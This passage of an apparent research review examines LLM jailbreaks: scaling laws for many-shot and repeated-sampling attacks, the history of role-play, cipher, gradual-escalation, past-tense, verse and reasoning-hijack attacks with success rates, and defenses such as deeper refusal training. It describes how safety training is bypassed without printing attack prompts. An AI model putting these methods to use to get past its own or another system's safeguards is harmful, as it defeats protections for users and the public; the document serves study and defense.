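The theorem partly predicted this attack. It implied that such prompts exist and that adding more text of the right kind should make them more effective, and its proof builds the prompt from samples of bad behavior. But Wolf and colleagues did not propose an imaginary dialogue, and they could not say how many examples a given model would need. Three sentences were enough in their own test, while Claude 2.0 needed far more than five examples. The prediction that such prompts exist was also hard to refute, since failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Anil and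 colleagues cite the theorem only as related work and did not derive the attack from it.

They measured how the attack's strength grows with the number of examples, n. Averaged over requests, the negative log-probability of a harmful reply followed a power law,

−log P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−s) + L,

where C sets the starting level, s is the exponent and L is a floor. Suppose that C is 8, s is 0.3 and L is 0 for some request. The harmful reply then has a probability of 0.03% with one example, 0.7% with five and 22% with 256. A developer who tested only five examples might think the model was safe, but the law would have warned of the danger.

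The power law does not come from the theorem. A power law falls fastest at the start and then more and more slowly, but in the two-component example, the negative log-probability of the harmful component falls in nearly a straight line until that component takes over, then drops quickly to zero.

Anil and colleagues found power laws on harmless tasks too, such as answering trivia questions. They suspect that the attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and so had larger exponents. This suggests that larger models within a family may be more vulnerable, which researchers can test on later models.

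The law also offers a way to judge defenses. Safety training raised C but left s about the same, even when the training data included many-shot attacks. In the example above, doubling C would force the attacker to use about ten times as many examples. That would hinder the attacker, but not permanently if context windows keep growing. Lowering s towards zero would stop extra examples from helping.

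Other results suggest that the examples don't work only by adding up as evidence. Anil and colleagues found that examples from one narrow topic often failed on requests about another, while examples from varied topics worked. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that length matters most. Even repeated examples or random filler text could get past a model's safety training. Random text should be no more likely under a harmful component than under a safe one, so Bayes' rule doesn't predict that it would work. The theorem therefore doesn't explain these attacks, though it can still be true, since it only gives one way to build a successful prompt. Long prompts may weaken refusals in some other way.

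### Does safety training change only the starting odds?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, took the Bayesian idea further and derived a curve from it. In a version with two components, the probability of the next harmful reply after n examples is

(ρ₁P₁^(cn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(cn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(cn) + ρ₂P₂^(cn)).

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the starting weights of the harmful and safe components, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities those components assign to a harmful example, and c is how much each example counts as evidence. Unlike C and s in the power law, each of these parameters describes something about the model. Safety training could lower ρ₁, making harmful behavior less likely at the start, or change P₁, which represents what the model has learned about harmful behavior.

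Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models they had trained on artificial text. They fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest error, 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. But on seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. That comparison also measured how well the curves fit the data, which is easier than predicting new data. The researchers therefore don't claim to have proved that language models follow Bayes' rule.

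They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1-8B with the version trained to follow instructions and refuse. The training had lowered the starting weight of harmful behavior, but the harmful component still took over when the prompt contained enough examples. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' findings, since a lower starting weight delays the attack without stopping it.

A replication suggests this depends on the training. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1-8B. Nina Panickssery had also worked on the original study. They then trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that end with the assistant refusing or replying politely. On attacks that tried to make the model insult the user, the slope of the line on a log-log plot went from −0.013 to about zero, so extra examples no longer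 made the attacks more effective. The training nearly eliminated successful attacks at the longest length tested, and the model refused fewer harmless requests.

Differences in prompt length may explain why the two studies disagree. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 examples and tested with no more than 48, so no test attack had more examples than the longest training attacks. On one set of harmful requests, the slope flattened but did not reach zero, and they projected that attacks would start to work again at around 256 examples, which would need about four times the model's context window.

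Their result is consistent with the doubt about distinguishability. If a model has often seen harmful examples followed by a refusal in training, those examples are weaker evidence of how it will respond next. Either way, training can change the exponent, so a law fitted before such training would overestimate the attack's effectiveness afterwards.

### Trying again until something works

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) studied a much simpler attack, in which a program makes small random changes to a request, such as to its capitalization, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer. With 10,000 versions per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending Claude each original request once worked for 0.6% of them.

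The particular changes to a request seem to matter little. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful versions again, they got another harmful answer only about 20% of the time. But varying the request does help, since repeating it unchanged raised the success rate much more slowly than sending varied versions.

Over a wide range, the attack success rate (ASR) after k attempts followed the formula

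−log(ASR) = a·k^(−b).

For example, suppose b is 0.3 and the attack succeeds on 10% of requests at the first attempt, so a = −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves −log(ASR). The table compares this law with two other invented cases. In the first, every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. In the second, the chance per attempt is 10% for a third of the requests, 1% for another third and 0.1% for the rest.

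| Attempts | Power law, b = 0.3 | All requests at 10% | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 10 | 32% | 65% | 25% |
| 100 | 56% | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 75% | nearly 100% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 86% | nearly 100% | over 99.9% |

If every request were equally easy, the success rate would approach 100% far faster than the power law predicts. A request that succeeds with probability p per attempt fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual requests follow this pattern, so the slower overall curve must come from differences between requests. The easy requests succeed early, and further gains in the average then depend on harder and harder ones.

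The three groups in the table roughly follow a power law only until attacks on the hardest group succeed. The power law can continue only if there are always harder requests. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the overall curve follows a power law with exponent b when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions a power law requires this density. This is because most requests that survive k attempts have a p below about 1/k, and with this density the share of such requests is proportional to k^(−b).

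This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had broken every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the rise. The explanation uses no information about how the model refuses, and the same mathematics describes how often language models solve math problems when given many attempts.

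### How far the curves can be extended

A developer would like to test a few hundred attempts and predict what an attacker could do with many thousands. Hughes and colleagues fitted their law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The law consistently underestimated success on the models that were easiest to break, and in a safety test underestimating is worse than overestimating.

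Estimating the spread of p directly works better. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the success rate after n attempts is ASRₙ, the prediction for a larger number N is

1 − (1 − ASRₙ)·(n/N)^A,

where A describes how many requests are nearly unbreakable. With 60% success after 100 attempts and A = 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000. Predicting from 100 attempts to 1,000, the method had an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

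Feng and colleagues' measurements also show why a single attempt is a poor test. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a more elaborate attack on the first attempt but overtook it within 15 attempts. They caution that their fitted numbers apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests.

Researchers disagree about what happens at very large numbers of attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, added adversarial text to requests and sampled many replies. For weaker models under a strong attack, the share of requests still unbroken after k samples fell roughly as

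C·k^(−v)·e^(−mk),

which is a power law multiplied by an exponential. Their explanation is that a strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of a harmful answer, so none can hold out for long. For a stronger OpenAI model, m stayed near zero and the power law held.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) explains the exponential part differently. Any test uses a limited number of requests, so one of them must be the hardest, and once there are enough attempts to break it, the failures fall off exponentially. The three groups in the table follow this pattern without any change in the attack. Repeating the test with many more requests could distinguish the two explanations. If the limited set is responsible, the exponential drop should begin after more attempts, since a larger set will usually contain harder requests.

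Biroli also doubts the power law. In Biroli's model, each request has a barrier E, the average chance of success on one attempt is e^(−E), and the barriers follow a bell curve. This leaves fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a power law requires, so the exponent slowly rises as attempts accumulate. A fixed exponent would therefore underestimate the success of an attacker who makes many attempts. Biroli fitted five numbers to data from up to 100 variations of each request, and they predicted success at 10,000 variations. The language models tested were small, with three to nine billion parameters, and most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal version of the prompt, which an attacker with black-box access can't do. A smaller test that changed the text instead gave similar results.

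### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

These laws predict how many harmful requests will succeed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked instead how likely the worst prompt in a large batch is to draw a harmful answer. A company may test a thousand prompts before release and then receive billions. Even if none of the thousand draws a harmful answer, each has some small probability of doing so, and the highest of these probabilities give some indication of how risky rarer prompts may be.

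"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" converts each prompt's probability p of producing a harmful response to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, suggests that the highest score should rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, which means that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log p has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

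Jones and colleagues tested this on versions of Claude, using generated questions about dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Even with that wide a margin, a developer could tell whether to expect a failure among thousands of prompts or only among millions. Most of the tests measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of a useful harmful answer.

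The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the replies. It can therefore predict how strong the strongest of many similar questions will be, but it can't account for an attacker who switches to role-play or invents a new technique. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the prompts could cause failures their forecasts miss.

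### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Other scaling laws are meant to predict how often attacks will succeed on models that nobody has attacked yet. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) relates success to the gap in capability between an attacking model and its target. The researchers tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs, in which the attacking model wrote jailbreaks much as a person would. They warn that such attacks may stop working once targets become more capable than their attackers. If so, a low success rate could result from a weak attacker as much as from a safe target, and the same model could become easier to break as attackers become more capable.

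*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), which studied classification tasks, found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless developers had trained them explicitly for safety. When developers trained models on attacks, the larger ones learned from fewer examples.

In 2026, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran compared four types of attack by the amount of computation each used, and fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The power law for repeated attempts never levels off below 100%. The two findings may be compatible, because an attack can use its computation to refine a single prompt instead of drawing new ones at random. But someone who knows only the attacker's budget, and not the type of attack, can't tell which curve to use.

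### What laws can and can't replace

Scaling laws make quantitative predictions, which studies of a model's internals have mostly failed to do. Ben-Tov and colleagues could rank adversarial suffixes by how far they take over the model's attention, but the ranking doesn't give the success rate after 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues can estimate that rate for a known attack without looking inside the model. By the grades set out earlier, this is prediction within a family, and it is more precise than any prediction so far based on a mechanism.

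The laws are this general because they don't describe what makes a jailbreak work. The power law for repeated attempts requires only that requests vary widely in difficulty, for whatever reason. The law for many-shot attacks also holds for trivia questions. Knowing both laws would therefore give no reason to try translation or ciphers as attacks.

Knowing why an attack works can also help predict when a scaling law will stop holding. If many-shot attacks work because the model treats the examples as evidence about its own behavior, then training it to predict a refusal after such examples should flatten the curve, as Ackerman and Panickssery found. A developer could not have predicted this from the old curve alone. Changes outside the model can also have a large effect. Anil and colleagues cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2% by adding warnings before and after the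 prompt. A developer who had fitted the law without the warnings would have had to measure the attack again.

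## Which came first for other kinds of jailbreak, the explanation or the attack?

Scaling laws describe attacks that someone has already found. Users and testers found most other kinds of jailbreak without a published theory to guide them, and explanations appeared with the attacks or later. Verse is unusual because people used poems against ChatGPT from its first day, but nobody measured how well harmful requests written as poems worked until three years later.

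### Role-play

In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who wouldn't refuse. ChatGPT's users made the attack famous, but Anthropic had already described it in September 2022, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 324 people to provoke bad behavior from the company's models and released 38,961 of their attempts. Those attempts did not include role-play, which the researchers discovered in their own informal tests. They explained in one sentence that it exploits the model's helpfulness. This explanation resembles the idea of competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues published ten months later, but it appeared together with the attack and so did not predict it.

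Anyone who had read that passage could have guessed that role-play would also work on ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* lists acting, fiction and poems among the methods that users found almost at once. On 4 December, Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, described a prompt that made a game of asking for crime ideas. The following April, Fortune (2023) described a community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors looking for such prompts.

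Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared over the year after ChatGPT's release. Many combined role-play with other techniques. Of the 803 accounts that shared the prompts, 79% shared only one, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. The five best prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI seems to have responded, since on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Users could therefore keep role-play working by making small changes and trying again, without knowing why it worked. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks,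 and used the results to design a program that writes them automatically.

### Ciphers

In a cipher jailbreak, the attacker writes to the model in a code the model can read. Boaz Barak's Morse code post of March 2023 is the earliest public example with a clear date. Over the next two months, Wei and colleagues tested Base64 and ROT13 and explained the results by mismatched generalization. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, August 2023) credited both earlier sources and tested more codes. Its best English cipher had an average success rate of 72.1% on GPT-4 and 23.7% on GPT-3.5 across 11 kinds of harmful request.

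Some of their results support mismatched generalization. GPT-4 gave sensible replies to 94% of a sample of requests written in a simple letter-shifting cipher, while GPT-3.5 gave none, so only the more capable model could be jailbroken this way. Codes that the researchers invented, which could not have been in the pretraining data, did not work.

Another result is harder to explain. The cipher prompts also gave the model the role of a cipher expert and showed it three examples of harmful answers. Yuan and colleagues tried a version that kept the role and the examples but left everything in plain English. These are GPT-4's rates of unsafe replies to English requests about crime:

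| Prompt | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% |
| Plain request with harmful examples | 1.0% |
| Cipher-expert role and harmful examples, in plain English | 70.9% |
| The same, in the letter-shifting cipher | 73.4% |

Safety training covers plain English, so mismatched generalization does not readily explain the third row. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models have a "secret cipher" of their own. A simpler possibility is that the role and the examples together produced most of the effect, in which case the high rates for real ciphers partly reflect role-play.

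Yuan and colleagues wrote that their study "confirms and extends" the account of Wei and colleagues. At most, that account predicted another attack in a known family, since two codes had already worked. The same applies to a later test of the claim that new abilities bring new weaknesses. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, presented at a conference in 2025, describes an attack that teaches a model an invented code within the prompt, and reports that it worked better on more capable models. Invented codes had failed in 2023, so this weakness seems to have grown with the models' abilities, as Wei and colleagues expected.

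### Gradual escalation

An attacker can also start a conversation with harmless questions and move towards the forbidden request in small steps, building on the model's replies. Long before anyone published this as a named attack, people hired by Ganguli and colleagues were trying to provoke models in conversations of several turns. Wei and colleagues had left open how well multi-turn attacks would work.

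In April 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described a multi-turn jailbreak in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They first carried out the attack by hand and later automated it. The manual version succeeded on 69 of 70 combinations of ten tasks and seven models, with up to four attempts at each. Some of the tasks were mild, such as writing a profane rant about inflation. They cite several earlier multi-turn attacks, so theirs was not the first.

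The researchers who introduced this multi-turn jailbreak proposed an explanation at the same time. They suggested that models tend to follow patterns and pay particular attention to recent text, especially text the models wrote themselves. Researchers later looked inside models for the cause, for example in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), which appeared 15 months after the attack.

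Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts is the closest thing to an explanation that came before the attack. It implies that an attacker should benefit when each reply goes a little further than the last, and when the model's refusals are removed from the conversation. When a model refused, Russinovich and colleagues usually edited the question and sent it again, which removed the refusal. But the theorem covers any text typical of bad behavior, and it gives no reason to expect that starting with harmless questions would work well.

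### Rewording in the past tense

In July 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion reported that models often answer a harmful request when it asks how people did something in the past. Their paper, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, gives a success rate of 88% on GPT-4o with up to 20 rewordings of each request, compared with 1% for the direct requests. Some of that gap comes from the extra attempts, but future-tense rewordings worked less well, so the tense itself seems to matter.

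Mismatched generalization can explain this result after the fact, if we assume that safety training included too few harmful questions about the past. But the past tense isn't an unusual input in the way that Base64 is. The explanation doesn't specify how far a request must be from the safety examples before refusal fails, so before the experiment it gave no more reason to suspect the past tense than the future tense or more polite wording.

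### Verse

In a verse jailbreak, the attacker either asks for the answer as a poem or writes the request as one. Users tried the first form within days of ChatGPT's release. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a blog post of 5 December 2022, tested it together with requests for raps, code and dialogue, and rated the group "Confirmed, but inconsistent". The post suggested that the extra layer added by these formats gives the model "plausible deniability".

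In February 2023, the blog post *I am the Lorax, I speak for the ChatGPTs* described how ChatGPT wrote a poem containing offensive claims that it had previously declined to endorse. The blogger thought that asking for a poem took the request outside the safety training data. This is the central idea of mismatched generalization, which Wei and colleagues published five months later. The blogger applied it only to this case.

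Wei and colleagues included an attack called "poems" among their 30 methods, and it worked on 12% of requests to both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacker wrote the harmful request in prose and asked for a prose answer along with several harmless poems, so the attack tested distraction more than poetry.

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested the second form in November 2025. They wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 models. The average success rate was 62%, ranging from zero on GPT-5 nano to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then had a model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse, which allowed a direct comparison with the prose versions. These are some of the success rates:

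| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All nine companies | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The rise from 12% in 2023 to 62% in 2025 doesn't show that poetry became more effective, because the attacks, requests, models and judges were all different. On models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models Wei and colleagues tested, the converted poems succeeded less than 12% of the time. The comparison with prose is better evidence of poetry's effect. The success rate was higher for poems than for prose on 24 of the 25 models, and on Qwen3 Max it rose from 2.9% to 55.4%.

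This comparison still doesn't show why verse works. The poems also used metaphor and told small stories, and Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test these elements separately. So some of the effect could come from fiction, which users had listed as a separate method in 2022. The judges also counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so some of the responses counted as successes may contain little useful information.

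Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models often refused more than larger ones, and suggested that the smaller models may not understand the request in a poem. The GPT-5 models fit this explanation, with attack success rates on the converted poems of 6.1% for the full model, 3.7% for mini and 1.5% for nano. But OpenAI's two open models show the opposite pattern, with 23.3% for the smaller and 8.9% for the larger.

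Citing Wei and colleagues, Bisconti and colleagues class verse as a stylistic disguise, a form of mismatched generalization. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), also calls the results consistent with that account. The results do fit it, but a success rate of 5% would have fit as well as 72%. The account also doesn't explain why the same poems nearly always failed on one company's models and usually worked on another's. Bisconti and colleagues suspect differences in safety training, which companies don't describe in enough detail for anyone to check.

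### Attacks on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some attacks interfere with these steps. The *H-CoT* paper of February 2025 reported that one such attack cut the refusal rate of OpenAI's reasoning models from about 98% to below 2%. Mia and colleagues describe another, Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which uses long stretches of harmless reasoning to make refusal less likely. They caution that researchers have often tested such attacks only in controlled settings or on particular models.

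The explanations came with the attacks here too. "Chain-of-Thought Hijacking", from October 2025, examined a model's activations and argued that long reasoning draws attention away from the harmful request and weakens the signals that lead to refusal. A few months earlier, Ben-Tov and colleagues had similarly shown that adversarial suffixes take over the attention of the last tokens before the reply. The two attacks may share a mechanism, but nobody seems to have used the work on suffixes to predict the attack on reasoning.

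Wei and colleagues' warning about new abilities covers written reasoning, but developers could not have used it to decide what to test, because it applies equally to every other ability that models have gained since 2023.

### The record by date

The table lists these families and those from earlier sections in order of their first known public demonstration. Each grade refers to what researchers had published before that demonstration.

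| Family | First shown | How found | Prior account | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | September 2022 | Informal testing at Anthropic | None known | After the fact |
| Answers in verse | November 2022 | ChatGPT users | None known | After the fact |
| Ciphers | March 2023 | A computer scientist's experiment | None known for Morse code | After the fact; within a family for later ciphers |
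| Adversarial suffixes | July 2023 | Automated search | Conjecture based on adversarial examples, June 2023 | Close to a new family |
| Low-resource languages | October 2023 | Tests of translated requests | Mismatched generalization, July 2023 | Across families |
| Many-shot prompts | April 2024; short versions in 2023 | Lengthening a known attack | Theorem about long prompts, April 2023 | Partly a new family |
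| Gradual escalation | April 2024; other multi-turn attacks earlier | Conversations by hand, then automation | Open question, July 2023 | After the fact |
| Past tense | July 2024 | Tests of reworded requests | Mismatched generalization, with no mention of tense | After the fact |
| Best-of-N | December 2024 | Automated sampling | None known | After the fact; within a family once researchers had a scaling law |
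| Written reasoning | February 2025 | Tests of reasoning models | General warning about new abilities, July 2023 | After the fact |
| Requests in verse | November 2025 | Handwritten poems, then automated rewriting | Mismatched generalization, with no mention of verse requests | After the fact |

Researchers had published something that pointed towards the attack in only three of the 11 cases. Three of the other eight attacks appeared before July 2023, when there was not yet a systematic account of jailbreaks. The remaining five appeared when mismatched generalization and competing objectives were widely known as explanations, but neither explanation had singled them out.

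Of the three partial successes, only translation came from an account of how safety training fails.

### Could a catalogue forecast better than a theory?

Many of the attacks in the table resemble earlier ones. By October 2026, automated systems were building new attacks by revising and recombining old ones. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 47 known methods. If most new attacks arise this way, a good list of known attacks might predict the next one better than an explanation of why attacks work.

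Someone could have tried this in July 2023. Seven of the families in the table appeared after that month, and five of them resembled attacks that Wei and colleagues had tested, cited or listed. They listed translation, cited a multi-step attack on ChatGPT and tested several ways of altering the letters in a request, which Best-of-N does at random. They also combined poems with a harmful request. One of their less noticed attacks gave the model a few examples of harmful requests and answers, and worked on 53% of requests to GPT-4. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same method with more examples. Nothing on their list closely resembles the past-tense attack, and attacks on written reasoning had no target until companies released reasoning models.

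Five out of seven is less impressive than it sounds because an ancestor is easy to spot once the new attack is known. Mismatched generalization has the same weakness. A catalogue of 47 methods also produces far too many candidates, with 1,081 possible pairs and 16,215 sets of three, and gives no indication of which will work. Automated systems test candidates on models, so they discover attacks without forecasting them. They also start from known attacks, so even if their output resembles old attacks, that doesn't show that every new attack will.

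A theory could help by narrowing down which combinations to test. Adding up the success rates of the parts is unlikely to be enough, because it would not have worked for the role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues tested. To check whether a theory does better, one group of researchers could rank untested combinations by how well their parts had worked before, and another could rank them using measurements of a model's activations. Both would publish their rankings before anyone ran the attacks. If the second ranking predicted the results more accurately, that would be evidence that the explanation adds information missing from the catalogue.

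### What the record leaves out

The dates in the table show when attacks became public, possibly long after someone first found them. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organizations have "strong counter-incentives" against sharing what their testing finds, since the results can be offensive or embarrassing. They had also found other types of successful attack that were not in the data they released, and their paper describes only one of these, role-play.

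Records of users' attacks are incomplete too. Shen and colleagues collected prompts from Reddit, websites, public datasets and six servers on the chat service Discord, and relied largely on users' own labels to identify jailbreaks. A collection like this misses working prompts that people keep to themselves, perhaps so that companies won't block them. Mia and colleagues screened 271 candidate studies and methods to arrive at their 116 attacks, but academic surveys like theirs miss many failed attacks because researchers seldom publish them. If a theory predicted ten attacks and nine failed, it could look perfect because only the successful one was published.

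Secrecy could also hide successful predictions. Suppose a company's researchers deduce a new attack from a theory, confirm that it works and train the next model to resist it. If they publish nothing, outsiders may never see the attack succeed or learn that the theory predicted it. Explanations may therefore be more useful to the people with the best access to models than the public record suggests. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens without companies' internal records.

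Citations can make explanations look more useful than they were. Researchers who cite mismatched generalization may have derived their attack from that account, or they may have found the attack first and looked for an explanation while writing it up. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that safety training takes place in natural language and might not cover ciphers, which follows from the account, but they also knew that Morse code and Base64 had already worked. Bisconti and colleagues say they hypothesized that verse would work on models from different companies, but they published the hypothesis together with the results, so readers can't check which came first.

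## Do defences built on an explanation stop attacks they were not built for?

Researchers can also test an explanation of jailbreaks by building a defense from it. For example, if an attack works by removing a model's refusal signal, a model trained to refuse without that signal should resist the attack, even if its training included no examples of it. Readers can check this kind of prediction because they can see which attacks the researchers left out of the training data.

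Any extra safety training might stop an attack, so the test needs a comparison model trained on the same requests and refusals but without the step derived from the explanation. A model that refuses everything also stops every attack, so researchers have to measure refusals of harmless requests too. The attacks left out of training were usually public when the researchers designed the defence, so stopping them shows at most that the explanation predicts across attack families. Stopping people who know about the defence and try to get around it is a separate, harder test.

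### Safety training that reaches only a few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025, first posted in June 2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Llama 2-7B. The chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, while the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers wrote a short refusal opening for the base model and let it continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. Training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it how to begin. The researchers also ran both models over prewritten harmful answers and found that the models' next-token probabilities differed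 much more over the first few tokens than later on.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training produces this pattern because it does little to teach a model to refuse after a harmful opening. The example replies that people write for training don't start to help with a crime and then refuse. When developers instead score the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would do after a harmful opening.

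Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, but gives a harmful answer 90% of the time once it has started. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.009%, which looks very safe, but an attacker who can make it start complying will succeed 90% of the time.

This account would explain several attacks that researchers knew about before it was proposed. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Adversarial suffixes make the model likely to begin by agreeing, and repeated sampling at unusual settings eventually produces such an opening by chance. Further training on a few harmful examples changes the first tokens most. Qi and colleagues say that the account doesn't cover every weakness.

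The defense they derived from it is simple. They trained the chat model on 256 examples that contain a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Half the time they left out the harmful beginning, and otherwise it was 1 to 100 tokens long. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers. These are the attack success rates before and after:

| Attack | Before | After |
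|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes, main request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffixes, second request set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, main request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings, another request set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training examples closely resemble prefilling, so the first two rows are weak evidence that the defence stops attacks it was not built for. The other rows are better evidence because the training included no suffixes or unusual sampling. Suffixes still work almost a fifth of the time, which fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that they do more than produce an agreeing opening. The largest drop on six tests of general ability was 2.3 points.

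This experiment lacked a comparison model with the same extra refusal training but no harmful openings. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes one. The table gives attack success rates after plain refusal training, then after training on examples that also included harmful openings. Neither kind of training used CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task.

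| Model | Prefilling | Adversarial suffixes | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 82.7%, 3.0% | 62%, 50% | 58.8%, 46.7% |
| Llama 2-7B | 64.5%, 0.2% | 42%, 20% | 0.4%, 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0%, 0.6% | 78%, 40% | 77.5%, 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 10.0%, 0.2% | 40%, 2% | 73.9%, 73.9% |

Training on harmful openings nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks and weakened suffix attacks to varying degrees, but it gave no consistent protection against CodeAttack. This is roughly what the account implies, because teaching a model to refuse later in its reply may not help if it doesn't recognize a disguised request as harmful. Shallow safety alignment therefore seems to explain attacks on the opening of a reply, but does little to explain attacks that disguise the request.

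Qi and colleagues also predicted that if safety depends on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens during further training should preserve it. Ordinary training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a penalty that kept token probabilities close to their old values, mainly for the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%. The prediction could easily have failed, because the penalty left the later tokens much freer to change.

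Later work broadly supports the observation. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also found that safety training changes early positions most and leaves later ones close to the base model. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* treats the weakness as a special case of a broader one, in which a few tokens inserted anywhere in a reply can change how safely the model continues. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety training near the start of the reply but has the model write an explicit assessment and decision there instead of a fragile refusal phrase.

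### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found that one suffix weakened the refusal direction, but they did not test whether restoring the direction would stop the jailbreak. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models with four attacks: adversarial suffixes, PAIR (in which a second model keeps rewriting the request), AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts) and a set of handwritten prompts. When the researchers left the jailbreak in place but reset the activations along the refusal direction to their average value for plain harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

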